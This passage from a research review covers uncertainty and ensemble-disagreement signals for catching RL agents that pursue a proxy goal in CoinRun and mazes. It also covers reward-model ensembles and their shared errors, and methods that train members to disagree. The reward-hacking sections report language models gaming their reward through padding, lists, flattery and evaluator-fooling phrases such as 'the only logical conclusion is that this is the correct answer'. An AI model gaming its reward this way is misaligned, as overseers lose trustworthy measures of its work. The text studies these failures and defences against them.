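| Shortcut-absent: a feature that members rely on is missing | Often high disagreement, because some members guess and others still have their feature | Often high disagreement, because every member guesses, though the guesses can coincide |

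## Uncertainty signals in reinforcement learning agents that pursue the wrong goal

The timing of a rise in uncertainty matters for an agent in a way that it doesn't for an image classifier. A CoinRun agent chooses an action many times in each level, and its uncertainty score can rise at any of those moments. A supervisor can still guide the agent to the coin if the score rises when the coin comes into view, but not if it rises only at the end of the level, after the agent has gone past.

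### Actions, values and policies

The simplest uncertainty signal is one agent's action distribution, the probabilities its policy gives to the possible actions. Uncertainty is high when several actions have similar probabilities. This check needs only one network, but it doesn't measure disagreement between policies. To measure that, a designer can train several policies separately and compute variance or mutual information, or count how many policies choose the same action.

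The variance among several critics' value estimates can also serve as an uncertainty signal. Some agents have no separate actor and take the action with the highest estimated value. To save computation, researchers often give one network several output layers, called heads, that each estimate value. Values have an advantage over actions as a warning signal because they are predictions that later events can show to be wrong.

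Disagreement among value estimates can also guide training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses it to send an agent to situations it knows little about. This improved results on new levels of Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. The method probably wouldn't prevent the CoinRun proxy, because an agent can explore every part of its training levels without finding the coin away from the wall.

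### Ensembles in unseen mazes

Disagreement has been most useful to agents in Procgen's maze game, where a mouse has to find cheese. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why an agent should act differently when it is unsure, using the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can read a map, which works perfectly in the zoos it trained in, or peek through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. Training teaches it to use the map, but it may misread a new zoo's map, and then peeking is the better choice.

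LEEP trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. It also builds a combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescaling these numbers to add up to 1. Suppose three policies give going right a probability of 0.9 and going left 0.1, while the fourth gives going right 0.2 and going left 0.8. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for right and 0.8 for left, so the combined policy goes right 53% of the time and left 47% of the time, which is almost random, because one policy disagrees. If all four had given going right 0.9, the combined policy would have gone right 90% of the time.

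During training, LEEP penalizes each ensemble member for moving far from the combined policy. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better on new levels than an ordinary agent in three of four Procgen games and about equally well in the fourth. An ensemble without the penalty also beat the ordinary agent in the maze game, but by less.

Random actions are a slow way to search a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, which instead trains a separate policy to visit as many different places as possible, without any reward for finding the cheese. At test time, ten ordinary policies each choose an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, which keeps the agent from going back and forth between two spots.

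ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes after training on 200, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best. Exploration carried over to new mazes much better than cheese-finding did. The exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, while a policy trained to find the cheese scored 38.8% lower.

An ordinary agent solved 91% of its training mazes but only 56% of new ones, so much of what it had learned was specific to the 200 training mazes. Members of an ensemble probably memorise different details and so make different mistakes in a new maze, which may be why their disagreement was useful. These mistakes were capability failures, because the cheese was placed at random in both training and testing. Looking for cheese was the right goal throughout, and the agents were just bad at reaching it.

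Testing for a proxy goal requires what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels, such as mazes where the cheese is no longer in the corner it occupied during training. ExpGen was not tested on such levels. On ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is at the end as in training, its ensemble helped little, reaching the coin on 88% of new levels compared with 86% for an ordinary agent. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, compared with 200 for ExpGen, so their agents should have memorised even less.

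The zookeeper example suggests a sensible policy for levels where the coin has been moved. An agent unsure whether the coin or the right-hand end earns the reward could pick up the coin and then continue right, which would take only a few extra steps. But LEEP could not learn to do this from the original training levels, because resampling them never moves the coin, and the penalty only makes the policies more alike.

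ExpGen explores only when its policies disagree, and they may not disagree until the agent reaches the right-hand wall. In mazes, its exploring policy learned to avoid the cheese because reaching it ended the level and prevented the agent from visiting more places. Touching the coin also ends a CoinRun level, so an exploring policy might learn to avoid the coin, or the end of the level where the coin used to be.

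### Altered physics and corrupted images

Researchers have also tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect changes in an agent's surroundings. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a 12-by-4 grid. The agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. At test time they swapped the two sides.

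A network with ten value heads gave a higher variance in the swapped grid than in the original at every stage of training, so a threshold could have separated the two grids. Monte Carlo dropout did not separate them reliably, because its uncertainty was sometimes higher in the swapped grid early in training but later became higher in the original.

The grid encoding may have made this test easy for the heads. Each cell had its own input for whether it contained the target, so a target in the left half switched on inputs that had always been zero in training and whose weights were therefore still random. A coin on a ledge is unlikely to have the same effect, because image networks mostly reuse the same weights across the screen.

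Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They measured how often a random moment in the altered task had higher uncertainty than a random moment in the original. Guessing would score 50%. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble scored 99.3% when the pole was four times its usual length, while dropout's best result on that task was 78%. In the other control task, swinging a pendulum, dropout's best was 72.7% and the ensemble's was 61.9%.

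These are the best results from many altered versions, so typical results were lower. The choice of versions matters more, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first looked for changes that made the trained agent fail and then tested the detectors on those. An agent that can't balance a longer pole has lost a skill, and the test included no case where an agent could keep its skill and pursue another goal.

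Newer tests cover more kinds of change but show the same pattern. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, one of them based on ensemble disagreement, on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were accurate when the agent's observations were altered. All of them did worse on delayed observations and on changes to the effects of the agent's actions.

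*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes how such changes are commonly divided into sensory ones, which distort what the agent observes, and semantic ones, which change how the environment behaves. For each measurement the agent receives, the paper's detector uses only the recent average and how similar the latest value is to the ones just before it. This detector matched or beat much more elaborate ones, which suggests that the changes in these tests show up in fairly simple statistics.

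The moved coin doesn't fit either category well. The agent's view of the screen is accurate, and running, jumping and touching the coin all work as before. Only the position of one small object has changed. A detector that works very well on altered gravity might therefore miss the moved coin completely.

### Changes that a model has no reason to notice

An ensemble's disagreement can fall even when a change in physics makes its predictions worse. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Partway through 200 test runs, they made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing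 the lighting, which didn't affect how the block moved, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes.

The training data explain much of this. Friction was the same in every example, and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it. The current image and the robot's next push were therefore almost enough to predict what came next, and learning from the block's earlier motion would have improved the networks' predictions very little. When Khan and Šiljak removed that motion from the input, the error changed by a few percent at most, even on the slippery floor. A separate classifier could often detect the change in friction from the same image features, so the information was available but the networks did not use it.

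Khan and Šiljak conclude that networks that don't represent a change won't disagree about it, even if they start from different weights. Their ensemble was small, lightly trained and tested on only one task, but a fully trained published model also ignored motion. The same explanation could apply to CoinRun, where the coin's position relative to the wall was as constant in training as friction was in their experiment.

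### Asking for help with the moved coin

Trinh and colleagues ran the most direct test of uncertainty signals on CoinRun levels with a moved coin. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second, which served as the expert supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help on a moved-coin level, the expert chose the action for that step. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

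The agent asked for help when a score crossed a threshold. Five of the scores came from its action distribution: the entropy, the highest probability, the probability of the action it chose, and the logits behind those two probabilities. The thresholds came from ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of that probability across training steps.

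All five uncertainty scores helped, even when the agent rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent seldom asked when it came across the coin, and did so most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

A threshold that would have produced requests on 20% of ordinary steps produced them on close to 20% of steps with the coin moved, and the rates were similarly close at other thresholds. Moving the coin had barely changed how unsure the agent was overall, so a monitor that only counted how often the score passed the threshold would have detected almost no difference.

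Trinh and colleagues then tried anomaly detection, which looks for unusual observations instead of uncertainty about which action to take. A network learned to map observations from ordinary levels close to a central point, and the distance from that point served as the anomaly score. One detector used the screen image, and the other used the agent's internal features, taken from the layer just before its output. The detector based on internal features did clearly better than the action scores, while the one based on images did only slightly better.

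An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better than the five action scores and about as well as the anomaly detectors, even though it ignores the screen. The researchers suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level. If the agent asks on 10% of steps and spends 20 steps near the coin, the chance of at least one request there is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An agent that makes the same number of requests, but all at the right-hand wall, gets no help near the coin.

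Any action from an expert who knows where to go is likely to help, so an improvement over no help doesn't show that a score detects anything. The anomaly detector that used internal features also triggered requests for help throughout the level, and these were not correlated with the coin's appearance, so it may have done well for the same reason random requests did.

A late request for help can still be useful if the agent can turn back. In CoinRun, the agent can often go back after passing the coin, which is probably why requests at the wall improved the results at all. Trinh and colleagues object that waiting for a mistake defeats the purpose of asking, since in other settings the mistake may be harmful or permanent.

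### Whether the agent represents the coin

To find out how much better a good request strategy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert should act. One helper's input was the screen, and the other's was only the agent's internal features. Comparing them shows what was possible with different information, but the method isn't practical because designers don't normally have the test levels in advance.

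The helper that saw the screen and the helper that saw the agent's features both did far better than every other method, including random asking. The first called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The second called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It tended to call near ledges, which was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't tell where the coin was, because many coins in its training levels were on ledges.

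The second helper would have benefited from using the coin but relied on ledges instead, which suggests that the agent's features contained no usable information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That is probably a little too strong, because they didn't try to read the coin's position directly from the features, and the information could be present in an earlier layer or in a form that the helper failed to learn.

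If the conclusion is even roughly right, it limits every score computed from the agent's outputs. Two screens that differ only in the coin's position would produce nearly the same features, and therefore nearly the same action probabilities, so no threshold on such a score could separate them. An ensemble of five such agents, or dropout samples from any one of them, would have the same limitation.

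### Requests for help in other tasks

A larger study suggests that asking for help at random also works well in tasks other than the one with the moved coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of 19 tasks in which an agent must decide when to hand control to an expert. The tasks include small grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot arms. The study compares 23 methods, scoring each by the reward it earned minus a charge for the expert's time. It repeats the comparison with several charges because the cost of expert help varies in practice.

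No method was best in more than three of the 19 tasks. Asking at random, at a preset rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several tasks. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities did significantly better than anomaly detection in 10 tasks.

Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers on the test tasks, as in the earlier study. In 15 of the 19 tasks, helpers that saw the raw observations did better than helpers that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers take this to mean that an agent trained only to do a task on its own learns little about when it needs help.

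YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but its agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, and nothing deliberately moves the coin away from the right-hand end. The benchmark's results therefore mostly concern capability failures. It also doesn't test ensembles or dropout.

Its method of choosing thresholds shows how hard it would be to prepare for a proxy goal. Designers can't use the test levels, so they simulate the problem on training levels, with a poorly trained agent as the one that needs help and the fully trained agent as the expert. This gives reasonable thresholds for an agent that lacks skill. But if the fully trained agent has learned to go right, then going right counts as expert behavior in the simulation, and nothing on the training levels shows that this is wrong.

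### What the critic values

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic's value estimates depended on the coin, even if the actor's behavior did not. They used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

These are averages, so the critic could still have responded to the coin in some images and not in others. In images from the end of the level, maps of which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic may still be somewhat sensitive to the coin's pixels, but apparently not enough to change its estimate of a situation's value.

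In another test, the agent could walk through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so the actor had learned to go right. The critic, however, had learned to value the wall. It gave its highest value to the moment just before the agent passed through, at the place where the coin had been in training.

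Could a conflict like this serve as an alarm? It has some appeal, because the two parts already exist and the designer doesn't have to train an ensemble. The usual way to compare them is the temporal-difference error, which training already uses. It asks whether the last step went as well as the critic predicted:

error = reward received + discount × new value − old value

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the discount is 0.999 and the critic's value estimate is 9.9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. When the agent walks through without a reward, the error is 0.999 × 6 − 9.9, or about −3.9. A monitor would easily detect an error this large.

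With a solid wall, as in the normal game, the signal almost disappears. The agent stands at the wall, the level continues and the critic's estimate stays at 9.9, as if the reward were about to arrive. The error at each step is then only 0.999 × 9.9 − 9.9, or about −0.01. A monitor would have to detect, over a longer period, that the critic has predicted an imminent reward for, say, 50 steps without one arriving.

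Neither version would help when the coin first appears. At that point, the actor goes right and the critic gives higher values further right, so they agree. They conflict at the wall, where most of the requests based on action scores already occurred. This conflict also depends on the actor and critic having learned different proxies. If the critic had learned to value going right, it would have agreed with the actor even beyond the permeable wall.

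Checking predictions against events still has an advantage over comparing predictions with one another. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, the gap between the predicted and observed next image roughly doubled while disagreement among the predictions fell. They therefore recommend signals that check predictions against events, but these signals can rise only after something has gone wrong.

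### What an ensemble would probably report on one level

None of the CoinRun evidence about the moved coin comes from an ordinary ensemble or dropout. Trinh and colleagues scored a single agent, and Langosco and colleagues examined the behavior of one actor and its critic. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that ran either method on the moved coin, although an older one may exist. Any claim about an ensemble's uncertainty in this case is therefore a prediction based on these measurements and how disagreement scores work.

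In a hypothetical test, five agents differ only in their random seeds. One plays a level with the coin on a ledge about halfway along, while the other four receive the same screens and output the actions they would take.

At the start, the coin is out of view and the level looks like any other. The agents should all favor going right but differ somewhat over when to jump. Their disagreement should be about as high as on a new level with the coin at the wall, so it gives no reason for an alarm.

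Then the ledge and the coin come into view. If the way to the right is open, all five agents probably keep moving right with high confidence, so their disagreement stays low. The critics probably agree too, because the coin hardly affects their estimates. The ensemble is therefore likely to give no warning when one would be most useful.

Disagreement might still rise a little at the ledge, because the agents could differ over whether to jump. An alarm based on that disagreement would help, but it would be responding to the ledge and not the coin, like the helper that called the expert near ledges. It would go off just as often at ledges without a coin, and it would miss a coin lying on flat ground just behind the agent.

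In training, the agents hardly ever reached the right-hand wall without finding a coin there. The single agent in the help experiments was often undecided in this situation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may realise there is no coin, but this is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that it doesn't represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that it never learned what to do after reaching the end.

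A disagreement score would detect this indecision only if the agents favored different actions. If all five were undecided in the same way, a designer who monitored only mutual information would miss even the late warning that a single agent's entropy provides.

The five critics could also agree at the wall, since each may assign it a high value. Their agreement would be especially misleading there, because the agent will never receive the reward they all predict.

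This forecast would be wrong if one of the five agents had learned to look for the coin. Its action would differ from the others' as soon as the coin came into view, and the score would rise at the right time. This is possible, since retrained maze agents sometimes prefer different objects. But Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents behaved consistently across seeds, which suggests that such an agent would be rare unless the designers added levels with randomly placed coins or trained the agents to disagree.

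In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take screens from moved-coin levels, make copies with the coin removed, and compare the ensemble's disagreement on each pair. If the disagreement were the same with and without the coin, something else would be causing any warning near it. Researchers could also test dropout on the same pairs, and separate results for the start, the coin and the wall would show when each method gives a warning.

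## Reward-model ensembles that share the same errors

Ensembles also help produce the reward used to train language models. Unlike touching the coin in CoinRun, a good answer can't be detected by a simple rule, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a network to predict their choices. This network, called a reward model, gives each answer a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more confident the prediction. During reinforcement learning, the language model learns to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls.

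### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble of reward models should be harder to exploit if its members make different mistakes. Developers can average the members' scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula for M scores r₁ to r_M:

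combined score = −β ln[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_M/β)) / M]

A very large β gives the average of the members' scores, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If every member gives the same score, the formula returns that score whatever β is, so the choice of rule matters only when the members differ.

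In this invented example, five reward models score three answers to one question. One model greatly overrates an off-topic answer, and all five add about two points to a padded answer because it is long.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Off-topic | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −7.64 |
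| Padded | 1 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.98 |

Only the average ranks the off-topic answer above the correct one, but all three rules rank the padded answer first. Subtracting a larger multiple of the variance doesn't help, because the padded answer and the correct one both have a variance of 0.02.

### Different pretraining seeds and different fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much variety such an ensemble needs. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five models from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" combined five from the same run.

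The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models predicted human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to make the same overestimates.

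The researchers used a larger reward model to judge the summaries chosen by best-of-n. It scored them above the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. These results are for the largest size, with ensemble scores averaged. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors, but a separate language model without that training also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though averaging was usually among the best and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

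Reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its starting point and exposed more errors. In some runs, the judge's scores fell while the training reward kept rising. This was most common with single reward models and least common with pretrain ensembles.

Even pretrain ensembles did not stop several kinds of reward hacking. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.

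Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that all members share. The error behind the lists may be less widely shared, since training against three of the five members individually produced lists about half the time. If the other two rewarded lists less, an error can survive averaging even when not every member shares it.

They also suggest why disagreement among the members didn't reveal these errors. Like dropout in Liu and colleagues' digit experiment, ensembles tend to be uncertain mainly near the boundary, which in this case separates good answers from bad ones. Training can push the language model's answers far past that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

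### Shared errors in newer models

Newer reward models still have biases in common. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. All five preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

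All five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They didn't test the models as an ensemble, but an ensemble of all five would probably still reward overconfidence and agreement with users' mistakes.

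Length is an exception. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias. An ensemble containing both kinds could therefore give a padded answer conflicting scores. However, correcting one bias may only replace it with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a language model to exploit either length or flattery also made it exploit the other more.

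Ensemble members can differ in their starting model as well as their seed. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, found that model size and initialisation mattered most. This is consistent with the advantage of pretrain ensembles. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead trained several expert subnetworks inside one reward model and merged them. When judged by a larger reward model, their best versions generally beat ensembles of four differently seeded models under all three combination rules. But UMM-RM's scores also fell after a peak, so some reward hacking remained.

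Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried evaluators from different families of general language models, without special training on human preferences. A small language model solved school maths problems and was rewarded according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

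The researchers then averaged the judgments of the model itself and three other evaluators, one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which adding three evaluators had not done.

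### What more members can add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the judges, which may be reward models or language models. They also calculate how much additional judges help when their errors are correlated. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, then averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

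J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The judges may be more independent than this suggests, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge counts as an error shared by all the others.

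In another test, five judges scored 32 answers that a small language model had written to each maths problem. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using each answer's lowest score instead, or penalising the spread between scores, gave 10.8%, not a significant improvement. Five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. The test was small and the language model rarely solved a problem, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger systems.

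Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as developers average the scores of more reward models produced by the same random procedure, the trained language model's true performance approaches what it would achieve with the procedure's average reward model. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. That limit is the best achievable result if the procedure has no bias, but if its average reward model overrates long answers, adding reward models only makes the language model's preference for long answers more reliable.

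### Discounting reward by uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that agents should trust a reward less when it is uncertain. The method trains several estimators of an action's value and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. With the paper's standard settings, the agent chooses actions by

score = average value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

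where σ_m is the standard deviation among the value estimates and σ_h is the standard deviation among the annotators' ratings. An action with an average value of 8 keeps its full score if both spreads are zero. If the spreads are 1 and 2, its score falls to 2.

The proposal assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be:

expected |proxy reward − true reward| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

Here f is a function that increases with both spreads. If the estimators and the annotators all overrate the same action, both spreads can be close to zero while the reward is badly wrong. Making f(0, 0) large enough to cover the error would still satisfy the inequality, but f would then be at least that large everywhere, and a low spread would no longer indicate that the reward is trustworthy.

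The estimators can agree on a wrong reward even if they have learned no shortcut. If a trap gives 4 points on every visit, more visits should make all of them more certain of that value. Singha acknowledges that the estimators may reach "spurious agreement" and relies on disagreement among annotators to keep the uncertainty high.

The main experiments used grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps worth 4, although entering a trap was bad for the true objective. Singha simulated three annotators designed to disagree about the traps. One gave stable ratings close to the true reward, another consistently rated the traps as moderately attractive, and the third rated them erratically.

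On the smallest grid, a standard agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode late in training, and the full method reduced this to about zero. Discounting the reward only by the spread of the value estimates left 4 visits, and discounting it only by the annotators' spread left 9. Measuring both spreads without discounting the reward left 13.5. On the largest grid, an agent using the full method made 93.6% fewer visits to traps than a standard agent.

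These results support discounting when disagreement marks where the reward is wrong. The experiments don't test whether it does, because none had annotators who all overrated a trap by the same amount.

The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the proxy return and the true return on the smallest grid, but the average returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. Even 13.1 is far below the ordinary agent's gap of 77.6. The negative true return suggests that the agent learned to avoid the trap without reliably reaching the goal.

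### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization have different causes, although Singha treats them as the same problem. A language model that pads its answers because the reward model overrates length is doing what its reward encourages, whereas the CoinRun agents learned a proxy under a correct reward. Five reward models that all gave 10 points for touching the coin would agree and be right, so there would be no reason to discount the reward.

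Correcting a reward model that overrates length would remove the incentive to pad answers, but this remedy doesn't apply to CoinRun, where the reward has no such error.

Another difference is that training a language model amounts to a search for answers that score highly, so it tends to find whatever errors the reward models share. No such search picks coin positions that fool a CoinRun ensemble. The failure rate of reward-model ensembles during training is therefore a poor guide to how often an ensemble of agents would miss a moved coin.

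A reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality for much the same reason that an agent learns "go right" instead of "reach the coin". If all the members of an ensemble learn the same substitute, no way of combining their outputs will expose it. Different pretraining seeds made reward models more varied, but CoinRun agents trained from scratch differ from the first step, and they still learned to go right.

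## Making members disagree on purpose and supplying the missing examples

If separately trained agents all learn to go right, designers can't usefully make them differ by rewarding disagreement on the training levels. Going right and pursuing the intended goal call for the same actions there, so agents can earn the reward only by departing from correct behavior.

The two-weight illustration has the same problem. On the training examples, the spread is zero whether both members follow the proxy or one follows the proxy and the other follows the goal.

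### Members that fake diversity

Usually each network in an ensemble minimises its own error. In joint training, the networks instead minimise the error of their average prediction, which seems sensible because people will use that prediction. By the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, the ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions, so joint training rewards disagreement on the training data.

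Jeffares, Liu and colleagues compared separate and joint training on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. Five small ResNet classifiers reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. Joint training did worse with all eight network designs they tried.

They trace the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members predict 1 + c and 1 − c. Their average is exactly right, and their average squared error and their spread both equal c². If training gives the spread a weight of β, the loss is

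c² − βc² = (1 − β)c²

Separate training corresponds to β = 0. For any β below 1, the loss is smallest when c is zero. At β = 1, which is joint training, c has no effect on the loss, so the members can diverge without raising it. When β is above 1, a larger c always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues prove this last result for a broad class of loss functions.

They also looked for collusion in ensembles that predict numbers from tabular data. The spread rose sharply as β approached 1, and subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of it. Leaving out some members at test time then greatly increased the error, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled. An alarm based on such a spread would be useless, since a constant offset is the same whether or not the coin has moved.

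### DivDis

Disagreement is more useful on inputs where the competing features predict different labels. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) reward disagreement on unlabelled target data, meaning examples of the kind the system will be used on. They illustrate the method, DivDis, with training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier could label by the animal or by the background. The unlabelled pictures also include cows on sand and camels on grass.

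DivDis trains one network with several output heads, two by default, that share the earlier layers. Every head learns to predict the training labels, while a penalty pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled target pictures towards statistical independence. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the designer keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

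The training loss adds up three terms:

loss = Σ E(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ D(i)

E(i) is head i's error on the labelled data. I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. This differs from the disagreement score of the same name, which is high when members contradict each other. D(i) measures how far a head's mix of answers departs from an expected mix, and penalizing it stops a head from labelling every target picture a cow. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

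Suppose the target pictures contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, and one head classifies by background. The table shows the penalty for pairing that head with each of three possible partners.

| The other head | Pictures on which the heads differ | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes by the background | 0% | 0.693 |
| Gives the opposite answer every time | 100% | 0.693 |
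| Goes by the animal | 50% | 0 |

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always contradicts its partner still depends on the background.

The main test of DivDis used pictures of birds. In training, waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. Each method was scored by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. Adding the selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither model had learned to rely on the bird.

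DivDis also did well on the pictures that pair a digit with a photograph, where ordinary networks use only the digit. When the training data gave no reason to prefer either half, DivDis classified more than 75% of new combinations by the photograph, while the other methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to select the right head. A person could also choose the head without target labels, because heat maps of a training picture showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the photograph.

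DivDis was less impressive on a collection of celebrity faces where the shortcut was imperfect, scoring 55.0% on the worst group. The best competitor scored 81.1% when its designers could tune it with labels showing which examples broke the shortcut, but only 40.6% without them.

### Contradiction on outside data and different input gradients

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compare DivDis with a similar method called D-BAT. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally, and the next has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled outside data. If the two networks give "yes" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty on each outside input is

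−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the chance that two answers drawn from these probabilities differ. If both networks give 0.98, the penalty is about 3.2. If one gives 0.98 and the other 0.02, it is 0.04. D-BAT therefore rewards contradiction on every outside input, as with the head in the table that always gives the opposite answer, whereas DivDis rewards independence.

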